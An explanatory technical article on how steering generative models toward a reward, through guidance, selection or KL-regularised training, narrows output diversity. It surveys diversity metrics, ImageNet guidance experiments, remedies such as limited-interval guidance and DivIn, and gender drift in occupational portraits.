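# Loss of diversity when AI generation is steered hard towards a single reward

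## Steering a generator with a reward, and measuring diversity

Generative models are programs trained on large collections of examples to produce images, text or other data. Their output is partly random, so the same prompt can give a different result on each run. A generative model therefore defines a probability distribution, which gives each possible output some probability of appearing. If someone asks a language model a thousand times where to go for a weekend, it may suggest a beach 600 times, mountains 300 times and a city 100 times, and these shares describe the model better than any single answer does.

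Developers often want outputs that are better than the typical one in some respect. They measure this with a reward, a number for each output, where higher means better. Some rewards come from a rule or a calculation, such as a check that a sum is right or a physics simulation of how tightly a drug molecule binds. Others come from a reward model, a second model trained to predict the number. Developers often train it on pairs of outputs for the same prompt, where a person has chosen one output from each pair, and it learns to give the chosen output the higher number. For images, this number is a preference score, and PickScore, HPS and ImageReward are widely used examples.

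Steering a generator towards a reward moves probability to outputs that score well and away from the rest. Hard steering may leave the generator with a handful of near-identical outputs, and pictures of smaller groups or answers that express less common views may disappear early. Arithmetic shows when this should happen in theory, but checking whether it happens in practice requires measures of diversity, which often disagree.

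### Nudging, selecting and training

There are three ways to apply a reward to a base model, which is the generator before any steering. Guidance nudges each step of generation towards a higher reward and leaves the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged. Selection generates several complete outputs from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward, which is called best-of-n for n outputs. Training changes the weights so that the model produces high-reward outputs more often without guidance or selection.

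The choice among guidance, selection and training depends mostly on computation. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* that guidance and selection can be used immediately with any suitable reward but add computation to every output, while training requires a lot of computation up front. Developers can also combine these methods, for instance by selecting among the outputs of a model already trained on the same reward. Particle methods fall between guidance and selection. They run several generations in parallel, drop the unpromising ones partway and copy the promising ones.

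Guidance of images needs a short account of diffusion models, the family behind most of the image cases. In training, a program mixes a clean image with random noise. Jeon and Kim (2026), in *RadAG*, write the mixture as

z(t) = (1 − t) · clean image + t · noise

where t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (nothing but noise). A network receives the mixture, the value of t and the prompt, and learns to predict the direction that leads from the clean image to the noise. To make a new picture, the program draws pure noise and takes many small steps the opposite way, with a fresh prediction at each step, until t reaches zero. This learned direction is closely related to the score, the gradient of the log-probability of noisy images, which points towards noisy images that are more probable given the training data. (Most systems do all this on a compressed version of the image and decode it at the end.)

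Reward guidance adds a second adjustment to each step. The program computes which small change to the noisy image would raise the reward fastest and moves the image slightly in that direction, with a multiplier setting how far. Reward models rate finished pictures, but a half-made picture is still mostly noise, so the network usually guesses the clean picture from the noisy one and the reward model rates the guess. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) points out that this shortcut can be very inaccurate at high noise, and that the alternative, finishing several pictures from the current point and averaging their rewards, is slow and often takes too much computation. Guidance in practice therefore only approximates the theoretically correct adjustment.

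Steering towards a label or a text prompt fits the same scheme. The dominant method, classifier-free guidance, has the network predict the direction with and without the prompt, then exaggerates the difference. Jeon and Kim describe this as a tilt towards an implicit reward, which is the log-probability of the prompt given the noisy picture and doesn't require training a reward model.

### The reward-tilted distribution

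If expected reward were the only goal, the best possible generator would produce nothing but the single highest-scoring output. That would waste what the base model knows about plausible images and fluent text. It would also be risky, since a reward model makes mistakes and its favourite output may well be one of them. Most methods therefore include a cost for moving away from the base model, the KL penalty. For a base distribution p and a steered distribution q, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

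KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / p(y) )

with the sum running over all outputs y. It is zero when q equals p, and it grows as q puts weight on outputs that are rare under p. The quantity to maximise is then

J(q) = Σ q(y) · r(y) − (1/λ) · KL(q‖p)

where r(y) is the reward and λ is the strength of steering. A large λ makes distance from the base model cheap. (Many papers write β for the weight on the penalty, which makes λ equal to 1/β.)

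The best q has an exact form, and the proof takes a few lines. The version here is a slight rearrangement of the one that GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give. Define a new distribution

g(y) = p(y) · exp(λ · r(y)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives λ · r(y) = log g(y) − log p(y) + log Z. Put this in place of the reward in J(q), and the terms in log p cancel. What remains is

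J(q) = (1/λ) · log Z − (1/λ) · KL(q‖g)

The term with Z does not depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions are the same, so J is highest exactly when q equals g.

This g is the reward-tilted distribution, which is the base model's probabilities multiplied by exp(λ × reward) and rescaled. It matters because many methods target it. Uehara and colleagues show that gradient guidance, particle methods and best-of-n all approximate it in different ways, and it is also the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The same formula therefore predicts the behavior of image models under guidance and language models under training, to the extent that these methods approximate it well.

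Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the resulting distribution, because Z cancels it. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten, so values of λ from papers with different reward scales are not directly comparable.

### Three kinds of answer under a rising tilt

In the earlier weekend question, 60% of answers were beaches, 30% were mountains and 10% were cities. Suppose a reward model scores beach answers 1.0, mountain answers 0.9 and city answers 0.8. The differences are small, and many people would call all three answers good.

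At λ = 5 the multipliers are exp(5), exp(4.5) and exp(4), or roughly 148, 90 and 55. The products are 89.0, 27.0 and 5.5, which sum to 121.5, and dividing by that sum gives the new shares. The same calculation for stronger steering gives:

| Strength λ | Beach (reward 1.0) | Mountains (0.9) | City (0.8) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.950 |
| 5 | 73% | 22% | 4.5% | 0.969 |
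| 20 | 93% | 6% | 0.3% | 0.993 |
| 50 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.001% | 1.000 |

Over the whole range of λ, the average reward rises by 0.05, while the share of city answers falls from one in ten to about one in 130,000. The share falls this far because the exponential turns a fixed difference in reward into a ratio between probabilities, and that ratio grows without limit as λ rises.

The KL penalty is commonly regarded as protection against this, and it does protect, but less as λ increases. *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* (2026), for example, lists preventing mode collapse among the penalty's purposes. Moving all the probability to beaches produces a divergence of log(1/0.6), about 0.51. At λ = 5, this subtracts 0.10 from the objective, twice the 0.05 gain in reward, so full collapse makes the objective worse. At λ = 50, it subtracts only 0.01, and the best solution is very nearly full collapse.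 GX-Chen and colleagues describe a penalty weight equivalent to λ = 1,000 as commonly used, so 50 is not an extreme value.

If all three rewards are 1.0 instead, each share is multiplied by the same factor. Z contains that factor too, so it cancels, and the shares stay at 60, 30 and 10% at any λ. Steering can still remove most bad answers. Suppose half of the base model's answers are gibberish with reward 0, and the good half is split between beach, mountains and city in the same proportions as before (30, 15 and 5% of the total). At λ = 5, the gibberish falls to 0.7% and the good answers rise to 59.6, 29.8 and 9.9%.

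So strong steering narrows the range of good answers only when their rewards differ. When the rewards are equal, it never makes a rare answer more likely relative to a common one, a result that GX-Chen and colleagues extend to the ratio between any two outputs. But a learned reward model returns a decimal number, so it seldom gives two different good answers the same reward. A large λ magnifies the difference, whether it reflects quality or the chance preferences of the people who supplied the choices.

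### Measuring how much outputs differ

In the weekend example, the kinds of answer have names, so we can measure diversity by counting. Real images and texts don't have such labels. Most measures therefore use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained network assigns to outputs so that similar outputs get similar lists. The results depend on which similarities the network detects.

For images, a standard pair of measures is precision and recall, as defined in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* by Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019). They embed an equal number of real and generated images, usually 50,000 of each, and draw a sphere around each real image that reaches to its third-nearest real neighbour. Precision, which measures realism, is the fraction of generated images that fall inside at least one of these spheres. Recall, which measures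 coverage, is the fraction of real images that fall inside spheres drawn the same way around the generated images.

Suppose the real photographs are 60% dogs, 30% cats and 10% birds, and a generator makes only dogs, all convincing and as varied as the real ones. Precision is then close to 1 and recall close to 0.6. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found the same pattern with StyleGAN, a generator of faces. Heavily restricting its random input produced high-quality faces that were much alike in colour, pose and background, so precision was high and recall was low. The older Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the overall spread of real and generated embeddings in one number, which combines quality and variety. In their tests, a setting with good but less varied faces had about the same FID as one in which nearly every face was of low quality.

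Recall, too, can miss a loss of diversity, because it measures whether generated images reach a region but not how often. If birds fell from 10% of the output to 4.5%, recall could stay the same as long as the remaining birds still covered the region occupied by the real ones. Another problem is that the size of the spheres depends on the distance between generated images, so a few widely scattered images get large spheres that cover a large area. *VideoMDM* (2026), a paper on generating human motion, notes that this favours exaggerated diversity and proposes taking the radius from the real data instead.

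The most common diversity measure for text is mean pairwise embedding distance, which needs no real data for comparison. It is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of outputs. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If three of four answers are identical and the fourth has a similarity of 0 to each of them, three of the six pairs have distance 0 and three have distance 1, so the score is 0.5.

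The weakness of an average is that it flattens out. Sixteen outputs in eight equal groups, each unlike the others, already score 0.93, and sixteen outputs that are all different score 1.00. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, wanted a number that would double when the number of kinds doubles, and they took the idea from ecology, where an "effective number of species" does this. Their recipe starts from a table of the similarities between all n outputs, divides it by n, takes the eigenvalues of that matrix (numbers that show how many independent directions of variation it contains) and computes

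Vendi score = exp( −Σ eigenvalue · log(eigenvalue) )

The result is 1 when all outputs are identical and n when all are completely dissimilar. If the outputs fall into groups that have nothing in common, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the total. For example, ninety blue diamonds and ten yellow squares, with no similarity between them, give a score of 1.38, which is closer to one kind of output than to two.

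The Vendi score also detects differences in diversity that mean pairwise distance misses. Suppose two items have similarity 1 if they share shape and colour, 0.5 if they share only one of these, and 0 otherwise. A set containing a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle is plainly more varied than one containing two red squares and two blue circles. Mean pairwise distance is 0.67 for both sets, but the Vendi score is 2.8 for the first and 2.0 for the second. The score cannot distinguish good variety from bad, since a set of unrelated nonsense scores very high, and Friedman and Dieng advise using it alongside a measure of quality.

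Embeddings have trouble telling opposing statements apart. "The voting age should be lowered" and "the voting age should not be lowered" share a topic and nearly all their words, so an embedding may place them close together. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) addresses this with a classifier that judges whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The diversity score for a set of replies counts each contradiction as +1, each neutral pair as 0 and each entailment as −1. In the paper's example, a set of replies to a remark about wearing hand-me-downs contains two contradictions, three neutral pairs and one entailment, for a score of 1.

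They tested contradiction-based diversity on replies by people who were told always to vary their wording but only sometimes to vary their content. It correlated at 0.59 with the instruction about content. Distinct-n, which counts different word sequences and so measures lexical diversity, correlated at 0.34. On machine-written replies, where a randomness setting changed wording and content together, the correlations were 0.58 for contradiction-based diversity and 0.89 for distinct-n. Contradiction-based diversity therefore measures differences in what replies claim, but it is poor at measuring differences in phrasing.

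Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, use a rescaled version in which 0 means the outputs all entail one another, 1 means they are neutral, and anything above 1 means contradictions outweigh entailments. They warn that a high value may reflect a real range of positions or a model that contradicts itself, and that it is impossible to tell which from the value alone. They also count distinct word sequences, correcting for length because longer texts contain more of them by chance.

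Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, ran the most systematic check of how far these diversity measures can be trusted. They split diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread over them) and disparity (how different the categories are from each other). They then built series of five datasets of 10,000 items each, varying only one component within each series, and tested whether 21 measures ranked the five datasets in the right order.

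No measure responded to one component alone. Graph Entropy, which is computed from a network of links between embeddings, performed best on sentences from Wikipedia, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The Vendi score reached 0.77. The correlation for mean pairwise distance was about half what it had been on simulated data, and Su and colleagues recommend against using that measure at all.

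That verdict may be a little harsh. Mean pairwise distance did reasonably well on both balance and variety with a different embedding model, and ranking collections of 10,000 sentences is a different task from comparing sixteen answers to one prompt. But a finding based on mean pairwise distance alone is weaker than one that a second measure confirms.

### Less variety, mode collapse and a shrinking share

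"Loss of diversity" can mean three things, which can occur separately. Outputs may become more alike overall (less variety). They may concentrate on one or a few kinds even though other good kinds exist (mode collapse). Or a particular group or view may appear less often than before.

The weekend example shows how much these can differ. If the three kinds of answer have nothing in common, the base model's Vendi score is 2.45, and it falls to 2.02 at λ = 5, 1.29 at λ = 20 and 1.02 at λ = 50. Mean pairwise distance falls from 0.54 to 0.41, 0.12 and 0.01 at the same values of λ. At λ = 5, the Vendi score has fallen by only 18%, and there is no mode collapse, since all three kinds still turn up in any hundred answers, but city answers have lost 55% of their share. Someone who cares about city answers would learn little about this from the Vendi score and possibly nothing from recall.

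Conversely, a set of portraits of engineers may vary in age, clothing, lighting and background, and score well on every measure above, even though every engineer in it is a man. Friedman and Dieng point out that some earlier work used "diversity" to mean the representation of groups by attributes such as gender and race, whereas their own score measures variety in whatever attribute the user chooses. Karouzos and colleagues make a similar distinction for text. Their measures can show that a model's range of outputs has narrowed but not which perspectives are missing, and a model could lose some viewpoints while keeping a wide statistical spread. This matters for pluralism, a model's capacity to serve people with different values.

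Whether something counts as mode collapse depends on a judgement about quality. GX-Chen and colleagues informally call a distribution multimodal if all high-reward outputs have a high probability. By that standard, the generator at λ = 20 has collapsed if a reward of 0.8 is practically as good as 1.0, but has worked as intended if city breaks really are worse. Less variety can also be an improvement. A model that gives eight different wrong answers to a sum is more diverse than one that gets it right every time. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measure the loss of diversity among correct answers separately from the loss of wrong answers.

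Detecting a shrinking share requires labels, such as a classifier's label for the apparent gender of a face or a coding of the position a text takes. It also requires choosing a share to compare with. The base model's own share is the natural baseline for measuring the effect of steering, but it can be a poor standard of fairness. If the base model draws one engineer in twenty as a woman, steering that leaves that figure unchanged preserves the imbalance.

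## ImageNet pictures at rising guidance strength

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, such as tigers, castles and cheeseburgers. It is convenient for testing how steering affects diversity, because the real photographs show how much variety a generator should produce. The reward is also simple. It is the log-probability that a picture belongs to the requested class, so it doesn't depend on anyone's taste in pictures.

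### Classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance

When Dhariwal and Nichol wrote *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), generative adversarial networks (GANs) held most of the records for image quality. The two researchers suspected that this was partly because GANs could give up variety in exchange for quality. They wanted to give diffusion models the same option, so some loss of diversity was part of the design.

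Their method, classifier guidance, needs a classifier that can recognise classes in noisy images, since it has to judge half-made pictures. At each step, the diffusion model describes the next, slightly cleaner image by a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ². The program computes the gradient g, which is the direction of change that would raise log p(label | image) fastest. It then draws the next image from a Gaussian with the same variance and the mean

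μ + λ · σ² · g

The size of this shift follows from a short calculation. The goal is to multiply the bell curve by p(label | image) raised to the power λ. Each step is small, so log p(label | image) is close to a straight line with slope g around μ. For a single pixel x, the logarithm of the product is then, apart from a constant,

−(x − μ)² / (2σ²) + λ · g · (x − μ)

and completing the square turns this into

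−(x − μ − λσ²g)² / (2σ²)

plus another constant. This is the original bell curve, moved by λσ²g.

Multiplying by a power of p(label | image) is the same thing as tilting by a reward. If the reward is r = log p(label | image), then exp(λ · r) equals p(label | image) to the power λ. For a base model that already takes the label as an input, the target is therefore

p(image | label) · p(label | image)^λ / Z

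This reward favours pictures that are easy to recognise. Suppose the base model is equally likely to produce two pictures of corgis. One shows the dog from the front in good light, and the classifier gives "corgi" a probability of 0.95. The other shows the dog half hidden behind a sofa, and the probability is 0.60. At λ = 1, the first picture becomes 1.6 times as likely as the second. At λ = 10, it becomes 99 times as likely.

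Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a way to do without the classifier. By Bayes' rule,

log p(label | image) = log p(image | label) − log p(image) + log p(label)

The last term is the same for every image, so the gradient of the reward is the difference between two scores, one with the label and one without. A single network can learn both if the training program blanks out the label on some of the examples. (Blanking out 10% or 20% of labels worked about equally well in their tests, and 50% did worse.) To generate a picture, the program runs the network twice at each step and combines the results as

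(1 + λ) · prediction with the label − λ · prediction without it

Setting λ = 0 gives the ordinary model with no guidance. Some papers report the guidance strength as 1 + λ, so their unguided setting is 1.

Removing the classifier also answered a doubt about the earlier results, that guided pictures might have scored well by fooling the networks used to score them. Following a classifier's gradient is a known way to fool classifiers, and the standard quality scores for images depend on classifier networks. Classifier-free guidance does not follow any classifier's gradient, and it produced the same kind of trade-off between quality and variety.

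### Precision, recall and FID

Dhariwal and Nichol measured the effect on 256×256-pixel pictures by guiding two diffusion models, one that takes the class label as input and one that does not. Precision measures realism, recall measures coverage, and a lower FID is better.

| Base model | Strength λ | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With label | 0 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 10.94 |
| With label | 1 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 4.59 |
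| With label | 10 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 9.11 |
| Without label | 0 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 26.21 |
| Without label | 1 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 33.03 |
| Without label | 10 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 12.00 |

For the model with labels, increasing λ from 0 to 1 raises precision by 0.13 and lowers recall by 0.11. Increasing it from 1 to 10 raises precision by only another 0.06 and lowers recall by another 0.20. At λ = 10, about two thirds of the real photographs lie outside the region that the generated pictures cover. FID, which reflects both precision and recall, is best at an intermediate guidance strength.

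Guiding the unconditional model at λ = 1 did not lower recall, as the formula predicts. Tilting p(image) by p(label | image) to the first power gives p(image | label), the ordinary distribution of pictures in that class. If the requested labels come in the same proportions as in the data, the classes together add up to the original distribution. For this model, narrowing should start only above λ = 1, and at λ = 10 recall had dropped to 0.44.

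In the same rows, the model without labels at λ = 1 had an FID three times that of the unguided model with labels, although in theory the two should produce the same pictures, since both aim at p(image | label). The classifier gave the requested class a probability of around 50% for the guided pictures, which on inspection did not match the class. Raising λ to 10 fixed most of this, so strong guidance partly makes up for errors in the networks.

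Even with guidance, the diffusion model covered more of the real photographs than the best GAN in the comparison, BigGAN-deep, which had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.28. At λ = 1, the diffusion model produced single flamingos, tench (a fish) without a person holding them, and close-ups of ostrich heads, which the GAN's samples lacked.

High quality is sometimes possible with less loss of variety. At 512×512 pixels, guidance alone gave a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.42. When Dhariwal and Nichol guided small pictures and then enlarged them with a second, unguided diffusion model, precision was 0.84 and recall was 0.53. The FID of 3.85 was the best in that comparison.

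Ho and Salimans tested 128×128 pictures at many guidance strengths. With 256 steps per picture, FID was 7.27 without guidance, 2.43 at λ = 0.3, 7.86 at λ = 1 (slightly worse than without guidance) and 21.53 at λ = 4. One sentence in the paper says FID falls with strength, but the results table shows it rising from 0.3 onwards. The Inception score climbed from 82 to 421 over the whole range. This score rises when a classifier confidently recognises each picture and the pictures are spread over many classes, but it doesn't measure variety within a class.

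They did not report recall for this experiment, so its evidence for lost variety is less direct. A worse FID could also reflect the oversaturated colours they noticed at high strengths. But their sample pictures of one class, the malamute (a sled dog), become more alike as λ rises. Together with the recall measured in the earlier experiment, this makes lost variety the likely main cause of the worse FID.

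Ho and Salimans ended by warning that anyone using a method outside the laboratory that improves quality by reducing diversity must consider whether the loss is acceptable, and that it may do harm where some parts of the data are underrepresented. ImageNet scores cannot show this harm because they do not identify who or what has disappeared. Portraits can show it, and the effect of guidance on gender and race in portraits is a separate case.

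### Where the lost variety comes from

The tilted distribution explains part of the narrowing, but guidance does not sample from it exactly. Exact sampling would require tilting the distribution of clean images first and then working out the noisy versions of the result. Guidance instead tilts each noisy version of the original distribution separately. This is easy to compute, but it gives a different result because the order of tilting and adding noise matters.

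Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, worked out the size of the difference in a case simple enough to solve by hand. Each "image" is a single number. Over all classes, the numbers follow a bell curve with variance 2, and within the requested class they follow one with variance 1. They considered two common ways of generating samples. DDPM adds a little fresh noise at every step, while DDIM adds none, so that its starting noise fixes the result. Written in terms of λ, the variances of the outputs are

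tilted distribution: 2 / (λ + 2)

DDPM with guidance: (2 − 2^(−2λ)) / (2λ + 1)

DDIM with guidance: 2^(−λ)

All three equal 1 at λ = 0, and then they separate:

| Strength λ | Tilted distribution | DDPM | DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 9 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

In this example, guidance removes more variety than the reward requires, and with DDIM the gap grows exponentially. Real image models are less extreme. Bradley and Nakkiran note that the two samplers tend to behave alike in practice, for reasons they leave open. They also prove that when DDPM's steps are very small, each guided step amounts to ordinary denoising for the requested label plus a small random move towards a noisy distribution tilted at strength 2λ.

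Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance*, proved a more general result for data in which every class is a Gaussian cloud of the same shape. They measured diversity by entropy, which is higher when a distribution is spread more evenly. With DDIM, guided samples have no more entropy than unguided ones at any guidance strength. The theorem does not show that entropy falls steadily as λ rises, and it does not cover DDPM.

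They also found a case where strong guidance splits the samples into two groups instead of narrowing their range. Three clouds lie on a line, and the guidance aims at the middle one. Weak guidance draws the samples towards the centre of that cloud. When the program takes steps of a realistic size, strong guidance splits them, leaving a gap where the most typical examples should be.

Guidance can reduce diversity even when every picture in the requested class has the same reward. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, considered two classes that do not overlap. Every picture in the requested class then has p(label | image) = 1, so its reward is 0. Equal rewards leave the tilted distribution unchanged at any λ, so no diversity should be lost. Yet in their simulation, where the classes were two separate squares, guided samples bunched along the side of the target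 square farthest from the other square.

This happens because heavy noise blurs the two squares into each other, so the label of a point is uncertain early in generation. The label is more certain the farther the point lies from the wrong class, so guidance pushes the unfinished sample away from that class. A strong push carries the sample past the target class, and as the noise clears, it returns only as far as the nearest edge. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that, for two classes on a line and a large λ, nearly every sample ends up close to the far end of its class.

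The edge effect is less certain for real photographs. In the tests on handwritten digits, strongly guided samples overshot and came back as predicted. Samples of ImageNet tigers did not, even at a guidance scale of 25, probably because ImageNet's classes are not cleanly separated. They did move farther from the average picture of the other classes as guidance increased. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025), which studies many classes in many dimensions, connects a related distortion to the geometry of what it calls surface classes, so the effect may depend on where a class lies among the others.

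High guidance also produces implausible pictures, with garish colours or distorted shapes, but these have a different cause. In *On the Robustness of Distribution Support under Diffusion Guidance*, Cao, Wu and Chandramoorthy (2026) asked whether guided samples stay within the support of the class, the set of images that can occur in it. They assumed that the classes do not overlap, that each forms a convex region (one without dents or holes) and that the network's scores are exact. Under those conditions, samples converge to the support of the right class at any guidance strength and from any starting noise, with both DDPM and DDIM, because the pull towards the requested class always ends up stronger than the push away from the others.

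The result also holds for step-by-step programs if the steps are fine enough, though stronger guidance may require finer ones. But Chidambaram and colleagues prove that, however small the error in the scores, there are cases in which strong enough guidance takes samples outside the support. Overshooting moves an unfinished sample into regions that training data rarely reached, where the network's predictions can be badly wrong without adding much to its average error.

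Implausible pictures therefore come from an inaccurate network or from steps that are too coarse, but the loss of variety does not, because the bunching at the edge and the shrinking variances occur even with exact scores. A better network and more computation should make strongly guided pictures look more convincing but leave them just as similar to each other. This is a reasonable expectation for real image models but not a certainty, because the proofs concern very simple shapes.

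At low guidance strengths, some of the variety that guidance removes comes from the network's errors. According to Bradley and Nakkiran, Karras and colleagues argued in 2024 that unguided diffusion models produce outliers, which guidance avoids. Bradley and Nakkiran add an example in which a small network learns accurate scores near the main cluster of a class and poor ones elsewhere, so concentrating on the main cluster reduces errors. This is consistent with the rise in precision from 0.69 to 0.82 at λ = 1, but it doesn't explain the fall in recall, which means that the generator no longer covers some real photographs.

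### Changing when guidance acts, or where it starts

If outliers are the problem, the program could steer away from errors instead of away from other classes. Karras and colleagues tried to do this with autoguidance. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) describes the method as replacing the prediction without the label with the prediction of a weaker version of the same model. The two versions should differ most where the weaker one makes mistakes, so exaggerating the difference should improve quality without pushing samples away from neighbouring classes.

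A simpler remedy is to switch guidance off for part of the process. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) starts from a one-dimensional example in which the requested class has two peaks and the network's predictions are exact. With guidance at λ = 5 in every step, one peak almost entirely disappeared. Switching guidance off while the noise was high restored it.

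Diffusion models settle the broad composition of a picture first and the details later, so the effect of guidance depends on the noise level. At high noise, early in generation, guidance narrows the results for each prompt to a handful of standard compositions. At middling noise, it makes the picture's features more definite, which gives the crisp look that users want. At low noise, it does very little. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues therefore apply guidance only in the middle steps.

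On ImageNet at 512×512 pixels, guiding only 6 of the 32 steps improved the best FID of a leading model, EDM2-XXL, from 1.81 to 1.40. The best strength rose from λ = 0.2 to λ = 1, since guidance can be much stronger in the middle steps than in the early ones. A smaller version of the model improved from 2.23 to 1.68, and a model with a different architecture from 3.04 to 2.40. With an alternative to FID that uses other embeddings, the gain came mainly from higher recall, and precision barely changed. This supports the theory, because changing the guidance restored variety without any improvement to the network.

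Another remedy, condition-annealed diffusion sampling (CADS), weakens the label instead of the guidance. It adds noise to the label or prompt in the early steps and gradually removes the noise, so that the composition can form before the prompt has its full effect. The CADS paper also reports that applying guidance in only some of the steps, with varying strength, worked poorly.

Later measurements favour the simpler idea. In *Initialization is Half the Battle*, Li, Liu and Kawaguchi (2026) compared several remedies on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely used text-to-image model. They generated 10,000 pictures, about ten per ImageNet class, from the prompt "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and repeated the experiment five times.

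| Method | Recall | Vendi score | Precision | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 0.503 | 4.27 | 0.833 | 16.7 |
| Particle guidance | 0.502 | 4.40 | 0.835 | 17.5 |
| CADS | 0.528 | 4.38 | 0.832 | 16.4 |
| Guidance in middle steps only | 0.564 | 4.59 | 0.826 | 15.5 |
| DivIn | 0.569 | 4.69 | 0.825 | 16.2 |
| Middle steps and DivIn | 0.576 | 4.73 | 0.825 | 15.9 |

Measures of diversity can give conflicting results. For example, particle guidance, which generates several pictures together and pushes them apart, made the pictures differ more from each other by the Vendi score, but they covered no more of the real photographs.

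DivIn, Li and colleagues' method, changes only the starting noise. They noticed that some starting points lead many runs to the same picture. To detect these, the network predicts the finished picture from pure noise, once with the prompt and once without, and the program measures the distance U between the two predictions. A large U means the prompt is already steering strongly towards one result. Over 1,000 prompts, U had a rank correlation of −0.4 with the Vendi score, so a large U is a useful warning of low diversity but far from a complete explanation of it.

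The program then moves the starting noise x towards lower values of U:

new x = x − η · (τ · gradient of U + x) + √(2η) · fresh noise

η is the step size and τ sets how much diversity counts. The term containing only x stops the noise from growing too large, and the fresh noise keeps different runs from settling at the same low point. Removing the fresh noise lowered recall from 0.569 to 0.541. One such step is enough to get the results in the table, and it adds about 3% to the time per picture.

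The difference in recall between DivIn and guidance in the middle steps is within the run-to-run variation of about 0.01. Li and colleagues stress that the two can be combined, but the gain in recall from doing so is also within that variation. DivIn still trades precision for recall. Increasing τ from 0.6 to 1.0 raised recall to 0.607 but lowered precision from 0.825 to 0.807.

They also tested the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 on 500 general prompts, with four pictures for each. The Vendi score, which could be at most 4, was 1.80 with ordinary guidance, 1.86 with DivIn, 1.88 with CADS and 1.96 with guidance in the middle steps only. Adding DivIn to the last of these raised the score to 1.97, which means the four pictures counted as only about two different ones. This combination also lowered the preference score ImageReward to 0.50, from 0.54 with ordinary guidance. Some of the remaining similarity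 is appropriate, since all four pictures are supposed to show the same thing.

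## Gender and race in portraits as guidance rises

A prompt such as "a photo of the face of an engineer" doesn't specify gender or race, so the share of each group in the resulting pictures shows which groups guidance removes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, measured these shares for 33 occupations on three text-to-image models: Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5), Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2. They generated 100 pictures per occupation at each of five guidance strengths, repeated this with three seeds, and used a classifier to label each face as male or female. λ ranged from 1.5 to 11.5 on SD1.5, from 0.5 to 6.5 on SD3 and from 0 to 4 on FLUX.2.

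### Drift towards the majority

US workforce statistics show which gender is in the majority in 25 of the occupations. Kim and colleagues tried four neutral prompt wordings for each of these and compared the weakest guidance with the strongest across the 100 combinations of occupation and wording.

| | SD3 | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Male-majority occupations: combinations where the share of men rose | 75.0% | 96.2% |
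| Average rise in those combinations (percentage points) | 8.4 | 18.2 |
| Female-majority occupations: combinations where the share of women rose | 70.8% | 39.6% |
| Average rise in those combinations (percentage points) | 5.2 | 13.1 |

The real-world majority's share therefore grew in 73 of the 100 combinations on SD3 and 69 on FLUX.2. On FLUX.2, nearly all of the male-majority combinations became more male, but fewer than half of the female-majority ones became more female.

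The pattern on SD1.5 was noisier. Kim and colleagues think this is partly because their tests on this model started at λ = 1.5, while most of the drift happens under weaker guidance. SD1.5 was still far from balanced. At the guidance strength that produced the most imbalance for each occupation, the share of women was on average 32.5 points from an equal split, compared with 43.0 on SD3 and 44.3 on FLUX.2. A distance of 44.3 points means that about 94% of the pictures show one gender.

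Stronger guidance had no consistent effect on the racial mix of portraits, and smaller groups did not always shrink. On SD3, with four groups (White, Black, Asian and Indian), stronger guidance increased the majority's share for "author", reduced it for "singer" and "scientist", and increased the shares of two groups at once for "photographer".

### What sets the direction

Classifier-free guidance contrasts the prompt with an empty one, the null prompt, so what matters is how a group's share with the prompt compares with its share without it. Suppose gender were the only thing that distinguished one picture from another. The reward-tilted distribution would then give

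odds of a woman = (odds with the prompt)^(1 + λ) / (odds without the prompt)^λ

If women make up 30% of engineers with the prompt and 50% of people without it, their share falls to 16% at λ = 1 and to 1.4% at λ = 4. If they make up 55% of an occupation with the prompt and 60% of people without it, their share falls to 35% at λ = 4. Real drift is much milder because guidance also responds to everything else in the picture.

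The measurements fit this account. On the newer models, guidance switched from lowering the share of women to raising it at 61% on SD3 and 63% on FLUX.2. Because both figures are above 50%, Kim and colleagues infer that the null prompt leans female on both models. They suspect that developers rebalanced the training data or objective, but neither model's training details are public. If they are right, an attempt to include more women made guided portraits of many occupations more male.

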